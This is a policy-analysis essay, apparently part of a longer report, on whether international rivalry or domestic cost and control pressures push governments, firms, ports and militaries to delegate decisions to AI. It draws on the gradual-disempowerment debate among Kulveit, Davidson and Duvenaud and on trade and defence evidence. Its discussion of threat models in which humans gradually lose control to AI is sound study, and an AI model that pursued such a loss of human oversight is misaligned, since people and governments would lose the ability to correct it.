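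If a country that limits delegation to AI falls behind its rivals only slowly, the limit is easier to keep, because no government has to face the full consequences before the next election. But the country could also discover its mistake too late to recover quickly.

AI might itself change how much pressure states feel. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one state could use it to gain a monopoly on power. Power would then be highly concentrated and, if Milner and Solstad's relationship held, other states would adopt technology more slowly, although these weaker states would hardly be safe.

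Much faster growth would shorten the delay. If a rival's economy grew by 10 percent a year because AI did most of its work, the economy of a country growing by 1.5 percent would, relative to the rival's, shrink to less than half its starting size in ten years, which few governments could ignore. But a country that limited delegation only in its courts, benefits offices and care homes would probably not fall so far behind, because its exporters, laboratories and armed forces could still use AI as freely as the rival's.

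## The view that pressures at home are enough

A country with no foreign rivals might still hand its benefits offices and courts to AI. The systems could cost less than officials, ministers could find them easier to direct, and voters might not mind. On this view, most of the pressure to use AI in sheltered domains comes from inside the country, so it would continue without foreign competition.

### Cheaper offices and obedient ones

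Kulveit and colleagues supply most of the material for this view, although they also stress competition. They list three incentives for states to adopt AI:

- **Geopolitical competition.** Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose power to countries that rely on AI.
- **Administrative efficiency.** AI systems work around the clock, apply policies more consistently than officials do and may cost less in the long run, even if they are expensive to set up.
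- **Enhanced control.** As long as a government keeps control of its AI systems, they don't take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. They also make surveillance easier.

Only geopolitical competition requires a rival. Efficiency and control would tempt a government that had the world to itself.

But savings and control benefit different people. Savings go largely to taxpayers, who can decide as voters whether they would rather have the money or a hearing from a person. Control goes to whoever runs the government. A caseworker may excuse a missed deadline because the claimant was in hospital. The claimant may see that discretion as the best reason to have a caseworker, and a minister who wants strict enforcement may see it as a fault. A government can therefore want to delegate to AI even when most voters do not.

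Some of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe in the economy also affect sheltered employers. A care home has to pay social contributions for its staff and follow rules on wages and safety, but it has few such obligations when it uses AI. People may also stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take over, so a court could run short of clerks before any system can do their work. Cost disease, staff shortages in care, and citizens who use AI against tax and fraud agencies could all add to the pressure to delegate to AI.

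Professional standards could matter too. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in January 2026 that people will come to see letting a human surgeon operate as irresponsible, much like letting the surgeon's child operate during a visit to work. Patients could reach this view without comparing their hospital with a foreign one. The pressure would be hard to resist because it would come from the people whom a limit on AI is supposed to protect. It should be weaker where success is hard to measure. It is easier to show that an AI is better at surgery, where patients' recovery can be measured, than at deciding planning appeals, which often depend on how much inconvenience neighbours should have to accept.

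### How delegation could spread from the economy to the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not keep delegation in the economy from going too far, because the economy, culture and the state influence one another and nothing ensures that this influence serves people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

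In a country with exposed and sheltered domains, the process might go like this:

1. Exporters and banks delegate work to AI. Foreign rivals may hurry them, but competition between domestic firms could be enough.
2. More of the country's income goes to the owners of AI and less to workers, so the owners have more money for lobbying and advertising.
3. People who rely on AI at work and at home get used to its judgement and care less about having a human official.
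4. When a government proposes to automate benefit appeals, it meets strong support from industry and little resistance from voters.

Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. Suppose many people lose their jobs to AI and the state supports them by taxing AI profits. They then depend on the state for their income, and it relies less on their taxes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden, the state has repaired the economy but citizens have lost some of their influence over the state.

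The paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes mechanisms and illustrates them with historical examples, but leaves the measurement of these effects to future research. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by the researcher Tom Davidson, one of the paper's authors wrote that the economy and culture could easily push each other away from human control. Davidson replied that he did not see from the paper why the three systems would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. Both outcomes are possible, and neither man showed which is more likely.

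Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, as the Luddites did against power looms, and points to the American screenwriters' union, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He adds that the workers now threatened are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. Many judges, doctors and teachers already have strong professional bodies. He also expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union, for example, has a longer tradition of protecting workers than the United States.

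Comparing countries may help tell domestic pressure from rivalry. If rivalry drives delegation in sheltered domains, countries that face similar rivals should become more alike, as Waltz expected. If domestic pressure drives it, they should differ according to their budgets, unions and courts. The test is imperfect because the same cheap software is on sale everywhere and could make countries more alike without any rivalry.

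### A limit can be possible without being durable

If the pressure to delegate to AI is domestic, a country can limit delegation without other countries' agreement. The limit will last only if people obey it and it survives changes of government, budget crises and better AI.

Suppose a parliament passes a law that a person must decide every benefit appeal. During a recession in year three, the finance ministry gets an exemption for small claims. In year six, a new government widens the exemption. By year nine, AI drafts all the remaining rulings, and each referee signs 60 of them in an eight-hour day. That leaves eight minutes per case, less than the ten to thirty minutes that checking a draft takes in Nevada. The law is still in force, but people now decide few appeals in any real sense, and foreign competition played no part in the change.

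A treaty would not have removed any of these pressures. It might have made the law harder to weaken, but a constitutional clause could do that too, without foreign partners.

Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will be mostly stopgaps and will depend on international coordination. Without it, they warn, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. This concern applies less to limits confined to sheltered domains. They also warn that the more a limit costs, the more people will try to get around it, and this holds even without a rival. In the invented example of a public administration, the forgone saving rose from 2 to 6 percent of GDP as AI improved, so the temptation to get around a limit would grow even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

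Duvenaud worries instead that voters will keep asking for limits and not get them. He expects politicians to promise human oversight at every election and then find that they have no workable way to provide it, mainly because competition will leave any governing party little choice. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that rivalry between countries would be so fierce. Duvenaud also argues that governments do not hold votes on the questions they consider most important, such as whether to build nuclear weapons. But weapons belong to an exposed domain, and voters had much more influence over nuclear power.

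### Davidson's case for waiting

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important danger in its own right. He thinks its most convincing versions either depend on AI that does not pursue what people want or leave power with a small group of people. He also argues that people can deal with the problems as they appear, because a gradual loss of influence gives them time to understand it and they could use AI to help. A coup, by contrast, might succeed before anyone could respond, and its leaders would fight back. He would therefore leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment for later.

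This is a reasonable policy for mistakes that a government can undo. It is riskier if delegation leaves the government unable to take the work back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more, until their staff lose expertise and eventually nobody can challenge what the AI decides. The paper sets this in about 2049 and offers no evidence that it is under way. A benefits office could guard against it by having some referees decide cases without AI, but those posts would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

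Davidson also thinks coordination would be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. The dozens of people who run them would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep a bargain. One of the paper's authors replied that they would still have to agree on how to split the gains, and there is no obviously right way. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined hundreds of powerful people, many of whom had adopted ideologies that led them to believe nothing was wrong. Coordination is simpler if the pressure on sheltered domains is domestic, because one parliament can make a rule for every benefits office in the country, though it must then get thousands of officials to follow the rule even when they are busy.

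His most radical reply is that handing over decisions may be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want, could govern better. If so, the disappearance of a limit on delegation need not be a failure. Voters may, for example, have noticed that AI treats claimants more fairly than officials did.

In a reply, one of the paper's authors asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship. The author compares such leaders to the British king, who does not control many of the things officials do in his name. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was beheaded. Davidson answers that leaders would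 see the danger and change the AI's goals. That may protect the leaders, but it offers less protection to a claimant whose interests they do not share.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

Responding to problems as they appear works only if governments still listen when people complain. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. He thinks Canada's government ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because it needed people at work. AI that could do everyone's job would remove that need. It would also weaken strikes, since caseworkers who walk out have little leverage if software can take over their work the same day.

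The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), develops the comparison with states that depend on oil or minerals. Governments usually invest in people because productive people pay more tax and unhappy people can vote them out or revolt. A government with plenty of oil money needs its people's taxes less. Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because AI won't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

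Their own evidence is mixed. They quote a comparison by Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received just over $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Resource money therefore did not determine how a government treated its people. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, overlooks the fall in Oman's child deaths when it says most Omanis live in abject poverty.

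The comparison is most reassuring for countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. It still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its success doesn't show that a democracy could survive without those taxes.

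Limits on delegation in sheltered domains might themselves delay the arrival of a state that needs almost nobody's work. About 77 percent of American employment is in nontradable sectors. If most of those people keep their jobs, the government still needs human staff, and many households still earn wages that it can tax. A state that needs almost no workers would probably arise only after such limits had failed or had protected few jobs. The comparison with oil states therefore better explains why people might be unable to restore a lost limit than why they would lose it in the first place. One weakness in this defence is that taxes fund public employees' wages, so taxing those wages cannot replace revenue from the rest of the economy.

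Davidson accepts that governments may lose their reason to serve citizens, but he calls the result a concentration of power because a small elite would still be in charge. That distinction matters for humanity's fate, but much less for whether an ordinary voter can still insist on a human judge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They will at first, which is a reason to pass limits while governments still depend on the people who want them. *Position* gives the same reason for passing the tax it proposes early.

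### Where the three views disagree

Few people on any side doubt that exporters and armies face foreign pressure to delegate. The disagreement is about how far that pressure spreads, and how much pressure there would be without it. It comes down to these questions:

- How much do firms and financial centres really lose if they hold back, and how quickly?
- Does military rivalry affect only the armed forces, or does it change civilian offices too?
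- Will rising wages elsewhere make human-run services too expensive for public budgets?
- Can a government tax the gains from AI if the companies that earn them can leave?
- Can foreign AI take patients, clients and pupils from local professionals, despite licensing laws?
- Must tax offices, police and courts automate once the people they deal with use AI?
- Will ageing countries have enough workers to keep care in human hands?
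- Do governments copy firms and one another even without evidence that delegation works?
- Have democracies kept costly limits on other technologies and markets for decades, and did people obey them?

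## Traded industries and capital markets

Foreign competition should push manufacturers, exporters and trading firms hardest to delegate to AI. If it pushes even them only weakly, it can hardly be what forces a benefits office to automate. AI is too new for anyone to have followed adopters and non-adopters for a decade, so the best evidence comes from the earlier spread of office computers and rise of Chinese manufacturing.

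### Chinese imports and European computers

China supplied 5.7 percent of the imports of the United States and twelve European countries in 2000, and 12.4 percent in 2007. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, examined whether European firms in the path of these imports adopted more technology. Their data on computers came from a company that surveyed workplaces and sold the results to IT suppliers such as IBM. For nearly 23,000 plants, they compared changes over five years:

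Δ ln(computers per worker) = α × Δ(Chinese share of imports) + country-and-year effects

The import share is for the plant's own industry and country, and the last term removes the effect of anything that affected a whole country in a given year. The estimate of α is 0.36, so if China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, plants in that industry had about 3.6 percent more computers per worker than they otherwise would have. Allowing each industry its own trend cut the estimated effect by half.

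Imports might have grown fastest in industries that were changing anyway, so Bloom and colleagues also used an event European firms did not control. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Europe removed its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. The quotas were decades old and uneven, covering 77 percent of cotton fabrics but only 2 percent of wool fabrics. Imports surged where the quotas had been tight. In these industries, a 10-point rise in China's share went with nearly 20 percent more computers per worker.

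Some plants upgraded, while others shrank. For each 10-point rise in China's share, the estimates imply that a plant lost about 3.8 percent of its jobs over five years if it had no computers, about 1.6 percent if it had the average of 0.58 computers per worker, and almost none if it had one computer per worker.

Bloom and colleagues then estimated how much of Europe's growth in computers per worker between 2000 and 2007 came from Chinese competition. Their answer was 13.5 percent:

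- 9.8 points came from plants that bought more computers.
- 3.0 points came from jobs moving to plants that already had more of them.
- 0.6 points came from plants with few computers closing.

Competition sped up adoption, and about three quarters of its effect came from plants that upgraded. But at least two thirds of the growth in adoption had other causes, even if one also counts the effect of firms moving some production to China. European firms were buying computers mainly because they were useful and getting cheaper.

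Another reason for caution in applying this to AI is that Chinese factories undercut European ones with cheap labour and had fewer computers. A rival that wins by delegating work to AI is a different kind of threat. The closest comparison in the study is competition from other rich countries, whose firms were also computerising, and it had no significant effect on European firms' technology. Bloom and colleagues suggest that such imports reduce the profits that pay for innovation, which may cancel out competition's incentive to innovate.

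### Why American firms patented less

In the United States, import competition seems to have reduced innovation. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched patents to American listed firms and followed the firms from 1991 to 2007. To isolate the part of import growth that came from changes in China, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries. For each percentage point of market share that Chinese imports gained in an American industry, its firms' patents fell by about 1.4 percent and their research spending by about 1 percent. The firms' sales, staff and investment also fell.

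This seems to contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding that European firms patented more, but that finding is the weakest part of their study. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in one of the study's checks and a problem with the way it counted patents. Bloom and colleagues had added one to every firm's patent count, because many firms had no patents and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Among textile firms, average patents then appeared to fall by 39 percent where Chinese competition was strong and by 63 percent elsewhere. Without the added one, they fell by 94 percent in both groups, mostly because the patent office had not yet processed recent applications. After correcting the errors, Campbell and Mau found that Chinese competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one. In *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021),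 Bloom and colleagues pointed out that patenting was only one of their nine results. Campbell and Mau did not test the result about computers.

The evidence from the two continents may therefore not conflict much on patents. Competition could also reduce patenting without stopping firms from adopting computers, because invention takes years of research that a firm has to fund from profits, while a firm whose profits are falling can still buy a computer. If European patenting did rise, Autor and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference. In a theory by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, competition encourages firms to innovate when they are close to their rivals, because a small lead lets them escape the competition. A firm far behind has little hope of catching up and may cut its research. Gaps between leading and lagging firms are wider in American industries than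 in European ones. Within the United States, patenting also fell more at weaker firms, though the difference was statistically clear for only one of the four measures of weakness.

*Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024), a later study of French firms, helps reconcile the results. It found that firms whose products competed with Chinese imports lost sales and jobs and innovated less, especially if their productivity was low. Firms that could use Chinese goods as inputs saw the opposite effect. Foreign AI will probably reach firms both as an advantage for their rivals and as a service they can buy.

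Subscribing to an AI service is more like buying a computer than inventing something, so competition should encourage it. Rebuilding a factory's work around AI is closer to a research project, and a struggling firm may not be able to afford it. Such a firm shrinks without delegating much, while stronger rivals take its customers. The industry as a whole still delegates more, roughly as Kulveit and colleagues predict, but the evidence on computers suggests that foreign competition would cause a modest part of the increase.

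### Which industries use AI

Exposure to foreign rivals does not seem to be the main reason for adopting AI in the United States, since manufacturing does not lead in adoption and schools are not near the bottom. The Census Bureau's business survey asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6 percent of businesses had done so in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, up from 17.3 percent the previous November. In health care and social assistance, which is almost entirely sheltered from foreign competition, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent, widening the sector's small lead over businesses as a whole.

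In the spring, 39.7 percent of information businesses and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all businesses nationally (Your AI Reference, 2026). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks industries using national figures from the previous winter, also puts education and professional services among the leaders. Construction, transport and agriculture lag, and manufacturing is in the lower half.

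| Sector | Tradability score | AI use by US businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 100 | Lower half of sectors, winter 2025–26 |
| Finance and insurance | 68 | 33.9 percent, spring 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 2 | 27.6 percent, autumn 2026 |
| Education | 1 | Among the leaders, winter 2025–26 |
| Construction | 0 | Among the laggards, winter 2025–26 |

Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the October figures, in which 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49. But size cannot explain why manufacturing is behind in AI use, since manufacturers tend to be larger than other firms. Pay explains somewhat more, because an hour saved is worth more in a bank than in a shop, but schools and clinics have overtaken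 factories without generally paying better.

The amount of digital work in a job best fits the pattern of AI use. Teachers, nurses, insurers and programmers, unlike bricklayers, spend much of the day reading and writing, which current AI does well. Retail is harder to classify. It had almost no AI-skilled staff in the 2010s, but using a chatbot to answer customers or write product descriptions doesn't require them.

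This comparison of a few sectors cannot rule out some effect of tradability. A better test would compare industries of similar size, pay and digital content that differ in their exposure to foreign rivals. The closest European study, *Artificial Intelligence* by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), covers 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. It cannot measure the effect either, because it gives each industry its own constant, which absorbs any fixed difference in tradability. It finds more AI adoption where firms had trained staff in IT and invested in how they organise work, and less where regulation restricted competition among suppliers, such as energy and business-service firms. Cette and colleagues think weak competition makes these inputs more expensive and gives firms less reason to use AI. If so, the competition that matters here is often between firms in the same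 country.

All these figures measure use rather than delegation, so a school where one teacher drafts a letter with a chatbot counts as much as a bank whose system rejects loans. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The broader wording may inflate the figures for sectors with a lot of office work.

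Other estimates are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, but its sample includes only businesses whose payments the fintech company Ramp can see. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) puts adoption at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Many people were evidently using it before their employers reported doing so.

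### What firms lose by holding back

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years, so a firm that ignored AI would, on average, have lost very little to rivals that used it. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, far below the 25 percent cost cut that ruined the invented exporter. But AI has improved quickly since they answered, and the average forecast is a poor guide to how a firm would fare if its closest rival gained much more.

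Exporters may gain more from AI than other firms. Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics*, compared American firms that employed AI specialists between 2007 and 2018 with firms that did not, matching them within each industry by size, age, profit margin and stock-market value relative to assets. Firms with AI specialists sold 18.6 percent more, and the difference was larger for exporters. How much larger is unclear, because the paper describes the exporters' gain as 25 percent bigger in one sentence and as an extra 26 percent of revenue in another, which are very different claims. Good management may also lead firms both to hire specialists and to sell more, and matching on size and age would not remove that effect. The specialists were building statistical models years before ChatGPT, so the result is only a rough guide to what AI does for exporters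 now.

Holding back on AI is less dangerous for a country as a whole than for an exporter. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of AI on dozens of economies over ten years. In its central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain something, because its use elsewhere makes their imports cheaper. But their exporters lose ground, especially in countries that specialise in services AI can do well, such as finance. A country that kept AI out of everything would thus be somewhat richer than if AI did not exist, but poorer than if it had adopted it. Limiting AI only in sheltered domains would avoid most of the exporters' losses.

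### The speed race in financial markets

In one corner of capital markets, competition leaves no room for human decisions at all. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained why they race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, and the race follows from that rule:

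1. A trading firm offers to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, hoping to earn the 2-cent difference, called the spread, from ordinary investors.
2. The price of a closely related asset jumps on another exchange, and the share is suddenly worth $100.10.
3. The firm tries to cancel its offer to sell at $100.01, while rivals who have seen the same jump try to buy at that price and make 9 cents.
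4. Whichever message arrives first wins. If five equally fast firms take part, the one that made the offer has four rivals and loses four times in five.
5. To cover these losses, firms set a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

In the simplest version of the model, the spread s satisfies

λ₁ × s/2 = λ₂ × P(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

where λ₁ is how often investors arrive to trade, λ₂ is how often the value jumps and J is the size of the jump. The left side is what a firm earns from investors, and the right side is what rivals can take from stale offers. Speed appears nowhere in the equation. If every firm becomes twice as fast, each has spent money and the prize is the same size as before.

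Budish and colleagues tested this on two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical chance to profit from a gap between their prices lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per chance hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities to cut the round trip by 3 milliseconds, but microwave links were soon faster.

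Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they do not show who lost a race. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill therefore obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the failed ones. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they report about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of trading, and six firms won more than 80 percent of them. Each race was worth only a couple of pounds on average, but the three estimate a total of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

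A firm that had a person approve each order would lose every one of these races and have to leave the business, so competition here has forced the highest degree of delegation. But this happened years before modern AI, with fairly simple programs, and language models are far too slow to take part.

The rivals can also be domestic. The pressure comes from the exchange's rule about the order of messages, which the exchange or its regulator can change. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then trading them all at one price, which would make a lead of a few millionths of a second almost worthless. A country that did this alone would risk some trading moving abroad, but investors might equally prefer a market that charged them less. The American exchange IEX has delayed incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second for about a decade and has kept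 some traders, though it handles only a small share of American trading.

### AI that trades and lends

Outside high-speed trading, financial firms have been more careful about letting AI make decisions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, three quarters of firms used AI. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55 percent of AI uses, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the fully autonomous share could now be considerably higher. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance.

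Lending shows that a limit on delegation to AI can survive in an industry exposed to international competition. European data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine, and where it allows exceptions, customers can usually demand that a person review the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. This raises lenders' costs, but foreign banks that lend to people in the EU must follow the same law, so they cannot undercut local banks by using cheaper, fully automated refusals. The rule depends on where the customer is, so local lenders do not have this protection when they compete for customers in Asia.

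### Why dockworkers could restrict automation

Container ports on the American East and Gulf Coasts compete for cargo, partly with ports in Canada and Mexico, and terminals in Rotterdam and Shanghai have run driverless vehicles and automated cranes for years. Yet the American dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has kept full automation out by contract. It struck for three days in October 2024, and automation was the last major issue it settled with employers. In February 2025, members approved a new contract that runs until September 30, 2030, and raises pay by 62 percent over six years. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing on staffing and protection for workers.

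The union enforces such terms closely. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using a system that let trucks through the gate without union labour. Such limits are unilateral and ports are exposed to international competition, but several things make the limits easier to keep than that exposure would suggest.

One labor contract covers the coast from Maine to Texas, so Savannah cannot take cargo from Charleston by automating first. Foreign ports are an alternative only for some cargo. Suppose keeping people on the cranes adds $100 to the cost of unloading a container at a U.S. port, and sending it to Atlanta through Canada adds $1,000. The importer would pay the $100. For a container going to Chicago, the Canadian route might add only $50, and the U.S. port would lose the business.

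The ban may also sacrifice less productivity than it appears to. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation, with mixed effects on performance. Automated terminals can still save on wages, which is why employers want them and dockworkers oppose them. If AI made these terminals much cheaper or faster, a detour could cost less than the extra expense of human crews for many more containers, and employers would have a much stronger case against the ban when the contract expires in 2030.

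## Militaries

Armed forces are the domain most clearly exposed to international competition, because an army that loses territory may never recover it. By comparison, a port can cut its fees to win back some of the cargo it has lost to a rival.

Small differences in speed can also decide a battle. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a fight between two forces that can see and aim at each other. If A and B are the numbers of units on the two sides, and a and b are the rates at which one unit destroys enemy units, then

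dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the fight. Suppose each side starts with 1,000 vehicles, and side A destroys targets twice as fast because software does the aiming. When B has lost everything, A still has about 707 vehicles. B would have needed about 1,414 to fight A to a draw. Numbers matter more than speed in these equations, since a force twice as large is four times as strong. Drones that fly themselves could increase both speed and numbers, because an army no longer needs a trained pilot for each one. Real battles rarely follow the equations closely, since they also depend on terrain, surprise and supplies, but commanders still don't want to be the slower side.

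### How rivalry affects different military functions

Much of what armed forces do is unlike that duel. The pressure to delegate depends on what a slower side would lose and how soon.

| Function | What a slower side loses | Pressure from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition and drone guidance | The engagement, within seconds or minutes | Very strong |
| Intelligence analysis | Targets that move before anyone finds them | Strong |
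| Planning and logistics | Time, over days or weeks | Fairly strong |
| Nuclear command | Little, if its weapons can survive a first strike | Weak |
| Personnel, pay and veterans' claims | Staff time and money | Very weak |

The war in Ukraine shows why drone guidance is at the top. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that drones able to steer themselves over this last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones flown manually. At those rates, an army would need about 125 to 145 self-steering drones to get 100 hits, or 500 to 1,000 manually flown ones.

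In these drones a person usually still picks the target and the software only steers. Both armies also avoid jamming without delegating anything, by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable through which the pilot keeps control. Drones that choose their own targets seem to be rare. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists who want to ban such weapons say that armies have used them in a few instances but not widely. After more than four years of full-scale war, the two armies therefore delegate a great deal of steering to software but, as far as anyone has documented, seldom let it choose whom to attack.

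In intelligence analysis, AI appeals to militaries mainly because it can handle a large volume of work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven system, which helps find targets in images and other data, could use about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An officer approves the system's proposals, but one who receives 100 an hour has only 36 seconds for each. Fear of a faster enemy can therefore lead officers to approve proposals with little scrutiny, even if the rules stay the same.

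Planning allows a little more time. In October 2025 Reuters reported a Chinese university's claim that its system, built on the DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The researchers were promoting their own product. A fast assessment can also be wrong, but a planning staff with two days can check it.

Personnel files and veterans' claims are sheltered, even where a defence ministry handles them. Britain's Ministry of Defence runs its own compensation scheme for injured service members, and a claim that takes six months gives no foreign army an advantage. In the United States, a separate department handles veterans' benefits. Since 2021 it has used software to gather evidence for some claims, mainly because it had so many, but its staff still decide them. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that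 will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a similar motive inside the Pentagon, where a memo presents AI as a cure for the "dysfunction" of outdated procedures for classifying documents. Classification is less sheltered than payroll because delays can hold up operations, but the Pentagon's own procedures caused the problem.

### What the United States and China are doing

American leaders justify their programmes by pointing to rivals. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* gives adversaries' heavy investment as the reason to move quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole Defense Department to become "AI-first". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says the order's seven leading projects cover warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (office work). As Defense One (2026)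 noted, Hegseth's strategy does not mention ethical use of AI. It requires the department to get new commercial models within 30 days of release, a rule that Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls "AI Model Parity".

The strategy applies a wartime argument for speed to offices that face no enemy. A minister who commands both the drone units and the payroll staff can order both to move quickly, and the payroll staff are poorly placed to object that they have no competitor.

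In September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American operations. The Pentagon has since set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But announcements are a poor guide to what soldiers have. An earlier programme, Replicator, promised thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 and, according to news reports, delivered hundreds. Strong rivalry did not remove the usual delays in buying and testing equipment.

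Outsiders know less about China. Its official doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and at a parade in September 2025 its army displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. Most of the other public evidence comes from procurement notices and research papers, which show what the army wants but not what it lets machines decide. This uncertainty can add to competitive pressure, because American planners who can't see how far China has gone may prepare for the worst case.

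### American rules on autonomous weapons

Many people believe that American policy forbids weapons that choose their own targets. It does not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. They distinguish weapons by what the human operator does:

- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot picked belongs here.
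- **Human-supervised:** the weapon can choose and attack targets, but an operator can watch and stop it.
- **Fully autonomous:** once someone has activated it, the weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human involvement.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. If an autonomous weapon requires senior review, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the armed forces can use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but Congress must then be told. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or mines.

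The directive is a kind of unilateral limit, and it lasted through three changes of president. But it restricts how the department adopts autonomous weapons without prohibiting their adoption. Officials have also said that rivals could compel the United States to build them, so the restraint was always conditional.

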